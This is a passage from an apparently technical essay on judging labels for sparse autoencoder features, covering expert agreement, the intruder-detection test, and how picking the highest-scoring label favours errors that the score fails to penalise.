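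This comparison is more independent than most, because the reference judgements aren't the scores under test. It still relies on one person's reading of the categories, with help from a language model. The 0.62 applies only to features that somebody had inspected. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' extensions scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features include many hard cases, so the classifiers may do better on the rest, but the shares in the table are still rough estimates.

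"Noisy" may also be too harsh a label for some features. *DECODE* suggests that polysemantic features, and features with a clear effect on the output, might need a category of their own. Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature is a likely example.

Agreement between the explainers can be misleading because different language models may share the same biases. *DECODE* adds the scores as a separate check, but they use random inactive text, and two of the three experts gave them little or no weight. Otherwise the experts saw only activating examples, so they could easily accept an unfaithful label like "the word stop". One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature fires, which would help catch such labels.

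The agreed phrases can influence the expert too. One of the three experts read them before looking at the examples and later reversed three judgements. The two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

### Scoring a feature before labelling it

Many poor labels belong to features that have no clear pattern, and identifying those features first would save effort. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a way to do this without labels. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees five short texts. Four activate the feature to a similar degree and have their active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens marked. The score is how often the judge picks the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

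The two researchers took the test themselves for 56 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the top tenth of the activation range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the researchers (rank correlation 0.85). The test needs a capable judge, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

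Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that uses much less compute, which checks whether a small embedding model gives activating texts similar vectors. Its scores were mostly close to chance and correlated at only 0.48 with the human results, probably because the embedding model is not very sensitive to which tokens are active.

In another variant, all five texts activate the feature, but one activates it much more weakly or strongly than the others. When four texts came from the top tenth of the activation range and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. So for many features, weakly activating text looks different from strongly activating text.

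A low intruder score suggests that a new label won't help much. A high score shows that the examples have a recognisable pattern, but a label may still describe that pattern badly. The intruder is also not a near miss, so for the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a judge who noticed only the word "stop" would find almost every intruder. The random marks might also reveal the intruder, as marks did in the fuzzing tests that Chen examined.

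### Selecting for a score's blind spots

Any method that keeps the highest-scoring label will favour errors that the score doesn't penalise. Suppose an explainer writes "the word stop" one time in ten, and this label always scores highest because it is so easy for a simulator to apply. Someone who asks for one label will get this one 10% of the time. Someone who asks for 25 and keeps the best will get it with probability

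$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$$

The average score rises while the labels become less faithful. Fine-tuning a new explainer on the highest-scoring labels, as Choi and colleagues did, would then teach it to write broad labels more often. Real scores are noisier than this, and selection removes many plainly wrong labels, so the overall effect on faithfulness may well be positive, but it will be smaller than we would expect from the rise in score.

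Testing the winning labels on fresh passages only partly solves the problem. It reveals labels that won by luck, though this effect was small in Choi and colleagues' data, where scores on new passages differed by 0.04 on average. It doesn't reveal faults that every set of passages misses. For example, the bias towards recall that EleutherAI points out will persist on any number of test sets with the same mix of text. A second simulator doesn't help either if it is used on the same kind of text.

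A check is more informative if it uses a different kind of evidence from the score that selected the label. For labels chosen by simulation or detection, this evidence could come from near misses, newly written matching sentences, or an intervention if people will use the label for steering. These tests also miss some errors. If researchers selected labels by their results on near misses about the same subject, they would favour labels that get the subject right and the exact wording wrong. Researchers therefore need to keep at least one kind of test out of the selection process.
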